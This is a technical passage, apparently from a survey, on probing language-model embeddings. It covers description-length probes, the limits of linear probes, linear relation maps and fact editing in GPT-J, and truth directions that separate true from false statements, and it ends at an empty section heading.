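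Usable information depends only on the best probe in the family, however much data it takes to find it. Voita and Titov's measure, description length, includes that cost. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings but only Alice has the labels, which she sends to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits for p = 0.99. Bob also needs the probe, so in one version of the method, the online code, they build it together as follows:

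1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without using a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next, larger block, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose there are 16 labels, each "noun" or "verb", in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8. Encoding the first block takes 2 bits. If the embeddings separate nouns from verbs clearly, a probe trained on two labels might give the correct answers a probability of 0.9, and one trained on four might give them 0.99. The total is then about 2.5 bits. With arbitrary labels, the probe might stay at 0.5 until it has trained on eight labels and then reach 0.99, for a total of about 8.1 bits. Both probes finish with the same accuracy, but the arbitrary labels take more than three times as many bits to encode.

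Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, about 950,000 of each. Sending the tags without a probe would take 5.49 bits per tag. With ELMo's first contextual layer, the online code took 96 kilobits (of 1,024 bits each) for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, or about 0.10 and 0.56 bits per tag. The accuracies on the two tasks were much closer, at 97.5% and 91.9%.

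At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). This makes sense, since a word determines its random tag, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. But the code for the random tags was longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. At this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

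Description length also gives a clearer comparison with untrained networks. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random ones. The online code lengths, in kilobits, were

| Labels | Layer 0 | First layer, random | First layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Dependency type | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Phrase type | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
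| Semantic role | 381 | 365 | 212 |

For parts of speech and dependency types, the random network achieves more than 60% of the reduction in code length from layer 0 to the trained layer. For phrase types and semantic roles (who did what to whom), it achieves about a tenth. The trained layer gives the shortest code for all of these properties, but training makes a much larger difference for some than for others. Voita and Titov's statement that the random network benefits at most half as much from context as the trained network is true of the compression ratio, but not of the number of bits saved.

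These results show that probing can tell us something about embeddings. Description length detects what training changed, even though the random and trained networks contain the same information about the sentence. But description length doesn't identify what the probe has found, because a property that merely accompanies P could be just as easy to extract.

### Reasoning or test format?

A probe can have high selectivity even if it detects only a correlate of the property. Random labels are unrelated to both the property and its correlates, so such a probe will do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the property.

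Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built an example. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three tests, which they took to represent three kinds of reasoning:

- LogiQA 2.0, for deduction (applying rules)
- ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for induction (generalising from cases)
- αNLI, for abduction (choosing the best explanation)

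At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified with 100% accuracy whether held-out questions required deduction, induction or abduction. This score doesn't establish that the model represents the three kinds of reasoning separately, because each kind of question came from a different source. All the deductive questions came from LogiQA, for example, so the probe could have identified them by LogiQA's style. A probe trained to name each question's source was also 100% accurate, as it had to be, since the two sets of labels divide the questions identically.

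Sahoo and colleagues then predicted each embedding from the question's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the embeddings and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The first result is a good warning, but the drop to chance doesn't support this conclusion. If a model really did represent deduction, with an entry that is 1 for deductive questions and 0 for all others, the question's source would predict that entry perfectly. The procedure would then remove the entry along with the format, and a linear probe would also drop to chance. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal, and they leave subtracting only the number of options and the response length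 to future work.

Their other checks don't settle the matter. When they used only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options per question, the probe remained almost perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They also report that the number of options alone gives 33.3% accuracy. This is puzzling because only αNLI has two options, so a simple rule based on that number would get two thirds of the questions right.

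To see whether the model reasons differently on the three tests, they compared its written reasoning with descriptions of each type and found 42.5% agreement. But the comparison used cosines of last-layer embeddings, which can be very misleading without a correction for what all the embeddings share. The experiment therefore shows that the original 100% is not evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model lacks them.

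A better experiment would include several kinds of reasoning within each format, so that a probe could not predict the kind of reasoning from the format. Syntax tests with nonsense words apply the same idea by removing word meaning but keeping the syntax tree.

Control tasks can also help if researchers design them around a specific correlate. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when researchers patch them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's control tasks therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. A probe that detected only position would do equally well on the shuffled labels. All 50 probes did better on the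 real labels, where AUC was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes must have detected something besides position, although it could be another correlate.

### When a linear probe fails

If a linear probe can't predict P, it is tempting to conclude that the embeddings don't encode P, or at least that they don't encode it linearly. Neither conclusion follows. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims. Concepts are linearly represented if the embedding is a sum

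emb = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where z_i is the strength of concept i in the text and a_i is a fixed vector. They are linearly accessible if, for each concept, there is a probe vector b_i such that b_i · emb is close to z_i.

When there are more concepts than dimensions, a concept can be stored linearly even though a linear probe can't detect it reliably. Suppose an embedding has a single entry, to which concept A adds 1 when present and concept B adds 2. The entry is then 0 for neither, 1 for A alone, 2 for B alone and 3 for both. Both concepts are stored linearly, and each value corresponds to exactly one combination of them. But A is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2, so no single threshold separates the two cases, and a linear probe for A can't classify all four values correctly.

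The probe may not fail on the data used to test it. If B never occurs without A in that data, the entry is always 0, 1 or 3, and a threshold of 0.5 detects A perfectly. When B later occurs alone, the probe wrongly reports A. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of this kind in artificial data, where linear probes worked on familiar combinations of concepts but failed on new ones.

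A linear probe can still work when there are more concepts than dimensions, depending on how many concepts are present at once. A probe for concept i picks up b_i · a_j from every other concept j that is present. If the vectors are random and have length 1, and each probe uses its concept's own vector, these products are typically about 1/64 in size in 4,096 dimensions. If they all had the same sign, 100 other concepts present at full strength would produce interference of about 100/64, or 1.6, which is larger than the signal of 1. With random signs, the products mostly cancel, leaving about 0.16, and the probe would usually still work.

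Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are enough to keep the error small for every concept and every combination of up to k concepts out of m. Ignoring constant factors, linear probes need at least (k² / log k) × log(m/k) dimensions, and k² log m are enough. Non-linear methods need only about k log(m/k). For a million concepts with 100 present at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that non-linear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear ones 20,000. Many models have around 4,000. These estimates assume the unknown constants are 1, so they illustrate the difference in growth but don't predict in which real models a linear probe will fail. By the same rough calculation, about 1,400 dimensions would be enough for linear probes if only ten of the million concepts were present at a time.

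The non-linear alternative is sparse coding, which searches for a small set of concept vectors that add up to each embedding. On Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data, it was about 97% accurate on new combinations of concepts when they supplied the true concept vectors. When it had to learn the vectors itself, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for linear probes, but it was less accurate than them with many more concepts. On eight text-classification tasks with embeddings from Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, the two methods performed almost equally, with 95.79% for sparse coding and 95.62% for linear probes. Those tasks don't test new combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that does, so they have demonstrated the failure of linear probes only on artificial data.

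## Stored facts as linear maps and coordinates

A language model can complete "The capital of France is" although the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so it must have stored the fact during training. Such a fact has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an object (Paris). To say that a model stores it can mean any of these:

- The object is decodable, so that a probe can predict "Paris" from the embedding of "France".
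- A linear map computes the object, and the same map works for other countries.
- Particular weights produce the object, so that changing them changes the answer.

A model's ability to recall facts doesn't guarantee that a linear map can reproduce its answers. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of dozens of companies, but Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found no linear map that reproduced more than 6% of these answers.

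### Estimating a relation map

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the embedding of the last token of "Miles Davis" at some middle layer. Let o be the last-layer vector at the end of the prompt, from which GPT-J predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute o from s through many non-linear steps, which we can write as o = F(s). A relation map replaces all of them with

o ≈ Ws + b

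where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician.

Hernandez and colleagues don't fit W to labelled pairs, as one would fit a probe. They take it from the model's own derivatives. The Jacobian J₁ at a subject s₁ is a table of slopes, which gives the rate at which each entry of o changes with each entry of s. For embeddings near s₁,

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁)

which is J₁s plus the constant F(s₁) − J₁s₁. They compute this for eight subjects and average the results, so W is the mean of the Jacobians and b is the mean of the constants. Each prompt also includes the other seven examples, to make clear which relation is meant.

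For four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, o changed between 2.5 and 4.3 times as much from one subject to another as the slope W predicted. To correct for this, they multiply W by a number β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J.

This correction can change the answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the map's output as the average output for the example subjects plus β times a term for how the new subject differs from them. Suppose the average output gives "Paris" a score of 3 and "Rome" a score of 2, and the term for Italy is −0.3 for "Paris" and +0.5 for "Rome". With β = 1, the totals are 2.7 and 2.5, so the map answers "Paris". With β = 2.25, they are about 2.3 and 3.1, so it answers "Rome".

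Hernandez and colleagues score a map in two ways. The first, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model have the same most likely next token. Averaged over all relations, it was 43% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25. With β = 0, the map gives every subject the same answer, which still matched the model's 17% of the time.

Causality runs the map backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, take the output vector o′ for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and compute

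Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues then add Δs to the embedding of "Miles Davis" inside the running model. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the most likely next word. An exact inverse works badly in practice because if W shrinks some direction to a hundredth of its length, the inverse multiplies any noise in that direction by 100. They therefore invert W only along the directions it shrinks least.

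Memorisation is less of a concern here than with a trained probe, because the map also gives the capitals of countries other than the eight used to build it. But the researchers still choose the layer, β and the number of inverted directions by trying many values.

### Which relations have a good map

The tests covered 47 relations and included only facts that GPT-J got right. These are some of the results, with the number of different objects in the data for each relation:

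| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person to university | 69 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Country to currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
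| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

In 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model for most subjects. Rohweder and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, where faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers.

Causality is usually higher than faithfulness, most notably for currencies. An edit is probably easier than a prediction because it only has to move one country's embedding close enough to another's for the model's own non-linear layers to output the second country's currency, whereas a prediction has to replace those layers.

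Adding one fixed vector to s, as in the analogy between "king" and "queen", was less faithful than the full map. Applying the map to the embedding at layer 0 was also less faithful, so the early layers must add information about the subject before the map can work. For athletes and their sports, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the later layers discard facts about the current word to make room for predicting the next one. When they made the sport the next word after the athlete's name, faithfulness kept rising in the later layers.

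Linear maps do worst on relations whose objects are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names to encode linearly at a single layer. The number of objects isn't the whole explanation, because the maps also do badly on the constellation relation, which has only 31.

Some of the better scores are also inflated, because a prediction counts as correct if its first token is correct. The 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J, since many names begin with "University". OLMo 3 7B gave "University" as its next token for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that output without identifying anyone's university.

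### When the map is right and the model is wrong

Hernandez and colleagues also used relation maps to read facts that are missing from a model's output. One kind of prompt contains two sentences giving Oslo as the capital of England, followed by an unfinished third. Another contains one such sentence and an instruction to repeat it exactly. GPT-J almost always continues with "Oslo", although it answers correctly without the distraction. When the researchers applied the capital map to the embedding of the last "England" in the prompt, the result was usually still London.

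They tested 11,891 prompts of each kind, covering many relations. With repeated claims, the model's most likely word was correct in 2% of cases and the map's in 54%. With the instruction to repeat, the figures were 3% and 63%. The correct answer was among the map's three most likely words in 71% of cases with repeated claims and 78% with the instruction.

The true object could therefore often be decoded from the subject's embedding even though the model's output depended on something else. The prompt gives the model a false answer to copy, and the model can copy it without erasing what earlier layers have already added to the embedding of "England". The experiment doesn't show whether the embeddings also mark the whole sentence about Oslo as false.

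### How often the training text mentions the fact

Countries and their capitals appear together in training text far more often than companies and their chief executives. To see whether this matters, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of 24 factual relations occurred together in the training text of GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo. OLMo's training text is public, and they could reconstruct the order in which it was used, so they also estimated relation maps for OLMo at eight points during training.

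The average number of co-occurrences had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. The correlations were lower for how often the subject appeared (0.66) and how often the object did (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had occurred together more than about

- 1,000 times in OLMo 7B
- 2,000 times in GPT-J
- 4,000 times in OLMo 1B

The thresholds held both early and late in training, so the number of times the pairs had appeared mattered, rather than how long the model had trained overall. The smaller OLMo model needed more exposure, but three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

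Merullo and colleagues report that linear maps consistently form above these thresholds but can also form below them, although in their conclusion they make the stronger claim that relations below a threshold won't have one. A model can also learn facts that appear infrequently. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo 7B named 84% of the constellations correctly after seeing five examples, although the linear map's causality was only 44%.

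Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the linear maps, because testing that would require retraining the models on altered text. Frequency also correlates with other properties of a relation. For example, a chief executive usually belongs to one company, so the relation between companies and their chief executives has many different answers as well as rare pairs. On OLMo 3 7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. That isn't directly comparable with 0.82, since they used a different model, a different score and a rank correlation, but it suggests that frequency leaves much of the variation in faithfulness unexplained.

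Relation maps can also help estimate what an undisclosed training text contained. Merullo and colleagues used the quality of the maps and the model's own probabilities to predict how often an object appeared in the training text. About 70% of these predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. Their estimates of how often a subject and object appeared together were hardly better than always guessing the average.

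### What the subject's embedding offers

Rohweder and colleagues could predict much of a relation's linearity without using the relation itself. They computed Jacobians for the neutral prompt "… is known for", averaged them over entities of the same type, such as countries, and applied the result to the subject's embedding. They then checked how high the output ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as the country's capital. Across 28 relations, the typical rank had a correlation of 0.77 with the faithfulness of the relation map in OLMo 3 7B, and of 0.42 to 0.69 in six other models. In two of the seven models, decoding the embedding with the model's output layer predicted faithfulness better.

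They conclude that a relation tends to be linear when its object is one of the things the subject readily brings to mind. When the model wrote freely about a country, it mentioned the capital 29% of the time, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father 11% of the time. The explanation works less well at the extremes. For example, people aren't known for the gender of their name, but the map still predicts it well, with only two possible answers.

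In another experiment, they swapped parts between the map for capitals and the map for largest cities, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The capital map produced the correct capital for 12 of them. It still produced 12 correct capitals when they kept its constant but replaced its country-dependent term with the one from the largest-city map. The constant alone produced none. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

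For Australia, the country's term might favour both Canberra and Sydney, while the constant favours capitals over other cities. W would then do less to distinguish relations than the formula suggests. But the sample is small, and even the unaltered map got ten of the 22 capitals wrong.

The account also works better for whole relations than for single facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between the neutral prompt's ranking of an answer and the map's ranking was only about 0.24. One reason is that the model can confuse a subject with something else that shares its name. For an actor named Rolf Thommessen, the top-ranked token was "whistlebl", apparently because the model associates his surname with a law firm known for its work on whistleblowing.

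### Latitude, longitude and dates

The object of a relation map is a word, but some facts are quantities. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted linear probes to the embeddings of names in Llama 2 and Pythia. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books, and their accuracy levelled off about halfway through the layers. Lee and colleagues count these results among the evidence for linear representations.

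For places, the probe has the form

(latitude, longitude) ≈ Ah + c

where h is the embedding of the place name, A is a matrix with two rows, and c is a vector of two numbers. Each row of A is a direction, so a good fit means that places lie roughly in the right order along a north–south direction and an east–west direction. Unlike a relation map, this probe learns from coordinates that people supply, and its output isn't something the model itself would compute.

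A linear probe can fit well even when the embeddings contain no map. Suppose a model's embeddings record only which country a city is in, with one entry for Norway and another for Italy. Oslo and Bergen are at about 60 degrees north, Rome at 42 and Naples at 41. A probe can predict 60 for both Norwegian cities and 41.5 for both Italian ones, which gives an R² above 0.99. If we leave Italy out when fitting the probe, it can't learn which latitude goes with the Italy entry, so it fails on Rome and Naples.

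Gurnee and Tegmark left whole regions out of the training data, and their probes did worse on those regions than on familiar ones, but still better than chance. The embeddings seem to contain some geography beyond a list of countries, although simple word counts contain some too. Because the probes did worse on unfamiliar regions, a score from a random split of cities overstates how well the probe has found a single coordinate system.

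Neither test establishes that the model uses the coordinates. Testing that would require moving a city's embedding north along the fitted direction and checking whether the model's answers about the city's climate or neighbours change to match. Researchers intervened in a similar way on the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and replacing the count changed where the model broke the line.

### Editing a fact in the weights

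Relation maps and coordinate probes describe embeddings, but a model computes those embeddings afresh for each text, so the facts must come from its weights. In a common account, which Rohweder and colleagues trace through several earlier studies, feed-forward layers add a subject's attributes to its embedding, and attention heads then pick out the attribute needed to answer the question.

On this account, part of a feed-forward layer acts as an associative memory. A matrix M receives a vector k, the key, which identifies the subject, and returns a vector v, the value, which contains something about it. If the keys are at right angles and have length 1, M can store many pairs at once as a sum of tables, one per pair:

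M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying M by k₁ gives v₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ = 1 and all the other products are 0.

Meng, Bau and colleagues used this idea in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to change individual facts. To find where a fact was stored, they added noise to the subject's embeddings until the model lost the right answer, then restored the original vectors one at a time to see which brought it back. This pointed to the middle layers at the subject's last token. They then edited a feed-forward matrix there. Given a key k for the subject and a new value v that makes the model produce the new object, the edited matrix is

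M + (v − Mk)uᵀ, with uᵀk = 1

The edited matrix maps the key k to v, since Mk + (v − Mk) = v. The edit is rank-one because it shifts the output for every input along the same direction, v − Mk, by an amount that depends on the input's dot product with u.

The choice of u determines what else changes. Suppose the key for France is (1, 0) and the key for Italy is (0.6, 0.8). The simplest choice is u = (1, 0), but then Italy's value changes by 0.6 times as much as France's. The method instead uses

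u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the average of k′k′ᵀ over keys k′ from ordinary text. This choice minimises the average squared change over those keys. If 90% of them are (0.6, 0.8) and 10% are (0.8, −0.6), then u is about (1, −0.63), and Italy's value changes by only 0.1 times as much as France's. The rare key now changes by 1.18 times as much, compared with 0.8 before. The edit protects common inputs at the expense of uncommon ones.

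A successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared layers and found that how strongly the noise experiment linked a fact to a layer did not predict how well editing that layer worked.

The two results are compatible because each layer adds its output to a running vector. If one layer adds information favouring "Paris", another can outweigh it by adding more in favour of "Lyon". An edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the original answer came from there. Restoring a vector shows that the information passes through that point, but it may have come from several earlier layers.

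### Facts stated in the prompt

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) tested models on facts they could not have learned from training text. The models read made-up lists such as "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth." and answered questions about them. Zhou measured how the embedding at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists with different names and foods.

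Adding the average change to a question about the first fact of an entirely new list often made the model answer with that list's second fact. In tests of every switch between facts in four-fact lists, such vectors made the model give the intended fact in 84.1% of cases for Qwen2.5 7B, 53.9% for Gemma 3 4B and 36.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did.

The vector can't contain the answer, because it comes from lists with other foods. Zhou proposes that the embedding is approximately

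h = c + a_p

where c depends on the list and a_p depends only on the position p of the fact in question. Switching from the first fact to the second then changes h by a₂ − a₁, whatever the facts say. If we exchange the two facts but keep the same two questions, the change should be a₁ − a₂, the exact opposite. In lists of two facts, the average changes for the two orders had cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85 in the three models, where the prediction is −1.

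Position here means the order of the facts, not of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In every model, the embedding for questions about people like Carol was closer to the average for the second fact than to the average for the third in at least 96% of cases.

A relation map recovers the object's identity from the subject's embedding. Here, the embedding instead contains something like an address, and the model has to look up the content elsewhere in the prompt. Wattenberg and Viégas had warned that models might encode information by reference in this way, which would leave researchers with vectors that correspond to no concept. A probe trained to find "amaranth" in such an embedding could fail even though the model is about to output it.

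The addresses of later facts lie closer together, and the vectors were less reliable at reaching facts whose addresses were close to others. The vectors worked best for the first fact, and only in a limited range of layers. In Gemma, the score on one test fell from 44.3% to zero between one layer and the next. Beyond that range, embeddings increasingly contain the answer. The simple formula fits Qwen better than Gemma, since the position of the fact explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen and 29% in Gemma. In short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between the facts, the success rates fell to 44.5% for Qwen, 42.4% for Gemma and 14.0% for Llama.

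### Word relations as regions

A map with one output per subject suits France and Paris, but not relations like the one between "dog" and "animal", because a word can have many broader terms (animal, mammal, pet) and many opposites or parts. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) therefore look for regions. They hypothesize that a given word's broader terms all lie in one region and its parts all lie in another, and that flat boundaries can separate the regions.

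One way to express this, which they take from work on databases of facts, is to score a pair of words w and v with

e(w) · R e(v)

where e gives a word's embedding and R is a matrix for the relation. For a fixed w, this is a dot product between e(v) and a direction that depends on w, so the high-scoring words lie on one side of a flat boundary. The order of the words can matter. If e(dog) = (1, 0), e(animal) = (0, 1), and R takes (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 0) to zero, then the score is 1 for "dog" followed by "animal" and 0 for the reverse. That is correct for "is a kind of".

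Cao and colleagues studied six relations with more than 6.8 million examples. One-directional relations, such as those between a word and its more general terms or between a whole and its parts, occupied fairly distinct regions of the embedding space. The regions for synonyms and opposites, which work in both directions, were less distinct. Even for the one-directional relations, the embeddings reflected properties such as asymmetry only moderately well. Opposites may be hard to separate from synonyms because "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same contexts.

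Regions are a looser requirement than a shared direction, which may be why researchers find regions in cases where they don't find directions. Park and colleagues found shared offsets in Llama 2 for every type of pair they tested except part–whole pairs. Cao and colleagues cite a later study of the same model that found a direction from parts to wholes only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

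Probes for pairs of words also need to be tested on words that weren't in their training data. In an early study of BERT that Cao and colleagues describe, a probe for more general terms was over 90% accurate when its training data included the more specific word, but less than 60% accurate, close to guessing, when both words were new.

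## Directions that separate true from false statements

The embedding of a fact's subject can contain the right answer even when the model's output is wrong, as with London and Oslo. A stronger hypothesis is that the embedding of a whole statement encodes whether the statement is true, whatever its topic. A truth direction is a direction along which the embeddings of true and false statements separate.

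Several other properties can produce the same separation:

| Statement | True | Affirmative | Likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | no |

Truth and likelihood agree in statements without "not" but disagree in statements with it, so a probe fitted only to statements without "not" could be detecting either. A truth direction also has to differ from a direction for common beliefs, which would classify "bats are blind" as true, and from a direction for the answer the model is about to give, which can be wrong.

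### The difference-of-means probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied three sizes of Llama 2 using simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They also wrote negated versions and statements joined by "and" or "or". They used each country as often in the false statements about cities as in the true ones, so that the word "China" wouldn't reveal whether a statement was true.

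Marks and Tegmark looked for where a model might store whether a statement is true. They gave it two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and copied embeddings from this run into the first, one at a time. Copying embeddings at any of three places moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE": the city's name, the end of the statement (including the full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the embeddings already decoded to words like "true". They fitted their probes to embeddings from the end of the statement, and left out the examples and "This statement is:", so the model was not being prompted for a verdict.

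Their probe is the difference between two averages,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean embedding of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. After subtracting the overall mean, the probe classifies a statement with embedding x as true if θ · x is positive.

The difference of means, θ, can differ from the direction that logistic regression finds. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to an embedding and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while an unrelated feature adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). The true statements are then at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction, but it misclassifies two of the four statements because the unrelated feature also shifts the first entry. Logistic regression finds (1, −1), which classifies all four correctly. But adding (1, −1) to an embedding would also change the unrelated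 feature, so (2, 0) is better for interventions. Park and colleagues' best probe and best steering vector for gender differed for the same reason. To classify new statements of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark multiply θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix within each class, which turns it towards the direction that separates the classes better.

In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, so the probes don't depend on a particular topic or vocabulary. Likelihood could still explain this result, because a translation's truth had a correlation of 0.95 with its log probability (−0.89 for negated translations). Marks and Tegmark therefore fitted other probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims.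 These probes did well on ordinary translations but worse than chance on some sets where truth and likelihood didn't match, so likelihood can't account for everything the truth probes detected.

They also added θ to the embeddings at the end of false translations, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model whether each translation was true or false. To score the effect, they took the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", measured how much θ changed this difference, and divided the change by the normal gap between true and false statements. For example, if the difference is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, the gap is 1. If adding θ raises the difference for false statements to 0.25, the change is 0.85 and so is the score.

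| Statements used to find the direction | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
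| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Intervening with a direction found from statements about cities reversed most of the 13B model's average true-or-false output on statements translating Spanish words. The direction found by logistic regression classified the translation statements about as accurately but changed the model's outputs much less, so a direction's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works in an intervention.

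The last row of the table weakens the case that the direction represents truth, because a direction for likely text also changed the verdicts substantially. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because likelihood and truth are so closely correlated for these translations. Repeating the intervention on negated translations would better separate truth from likelihood. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using uncontroversial statements.

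### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that a truth probe can fail badly on negations. They rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks rather than single directions, and applied them to a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. Four layers from the end, a probe trained on other topics was 82.1% accurate on scientific facts but only 37.3% accurate on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the affirmative facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 56.8%.

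An accuracy well below 50% suggests that the probe detected something that "not" reverses, such as whether the earth and orbiting the sun go together. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that truth occupies two dimensions. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their proposal amounts to

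embedding ≈ c + t g + t p q

where c is a constant vector, g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction that separates true from false in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. The product t p is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so q tracks whether the city and the country belong together.

Suppose c is zero, g is (1, 0) and q is (0, 2). True affirmative statements are then at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so a probe fitted to them by difference of means has direction (2, 4). This probe gives −6 for true negated statements, which are at (1, −2), and 6 for false ones, which are at (−1, 2), so it misclassifies every negated statement. If we fit the probe to both affirmative and negated statements, the q parts cancel in the averages and the direction becomes (2, 0), which classifies all four groups correctly. Bürger and colleagues report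 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

Truth may take up two dimensions only in some of the model's layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored it by AUC, here the probability that a true statement gets a higher score than a false one. In layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted to affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements but had an AUC of about 0 on their negations, which means it almost always scored false negations above true ones. At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and g about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. In later layers, g explained more than q, and the probe for affirmative statements also worked on negations.

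Marks and Tegmark saw a similar sequence in Llama 2 13B. The axes separating true from false for statements about cities and for their negations pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then were at right angles, and finally aligned. But depth doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their probes failed in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model. They used an older model, non-linear probes and more varied statements, and any of these differences could explain the failure.

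### Finding truth without labels

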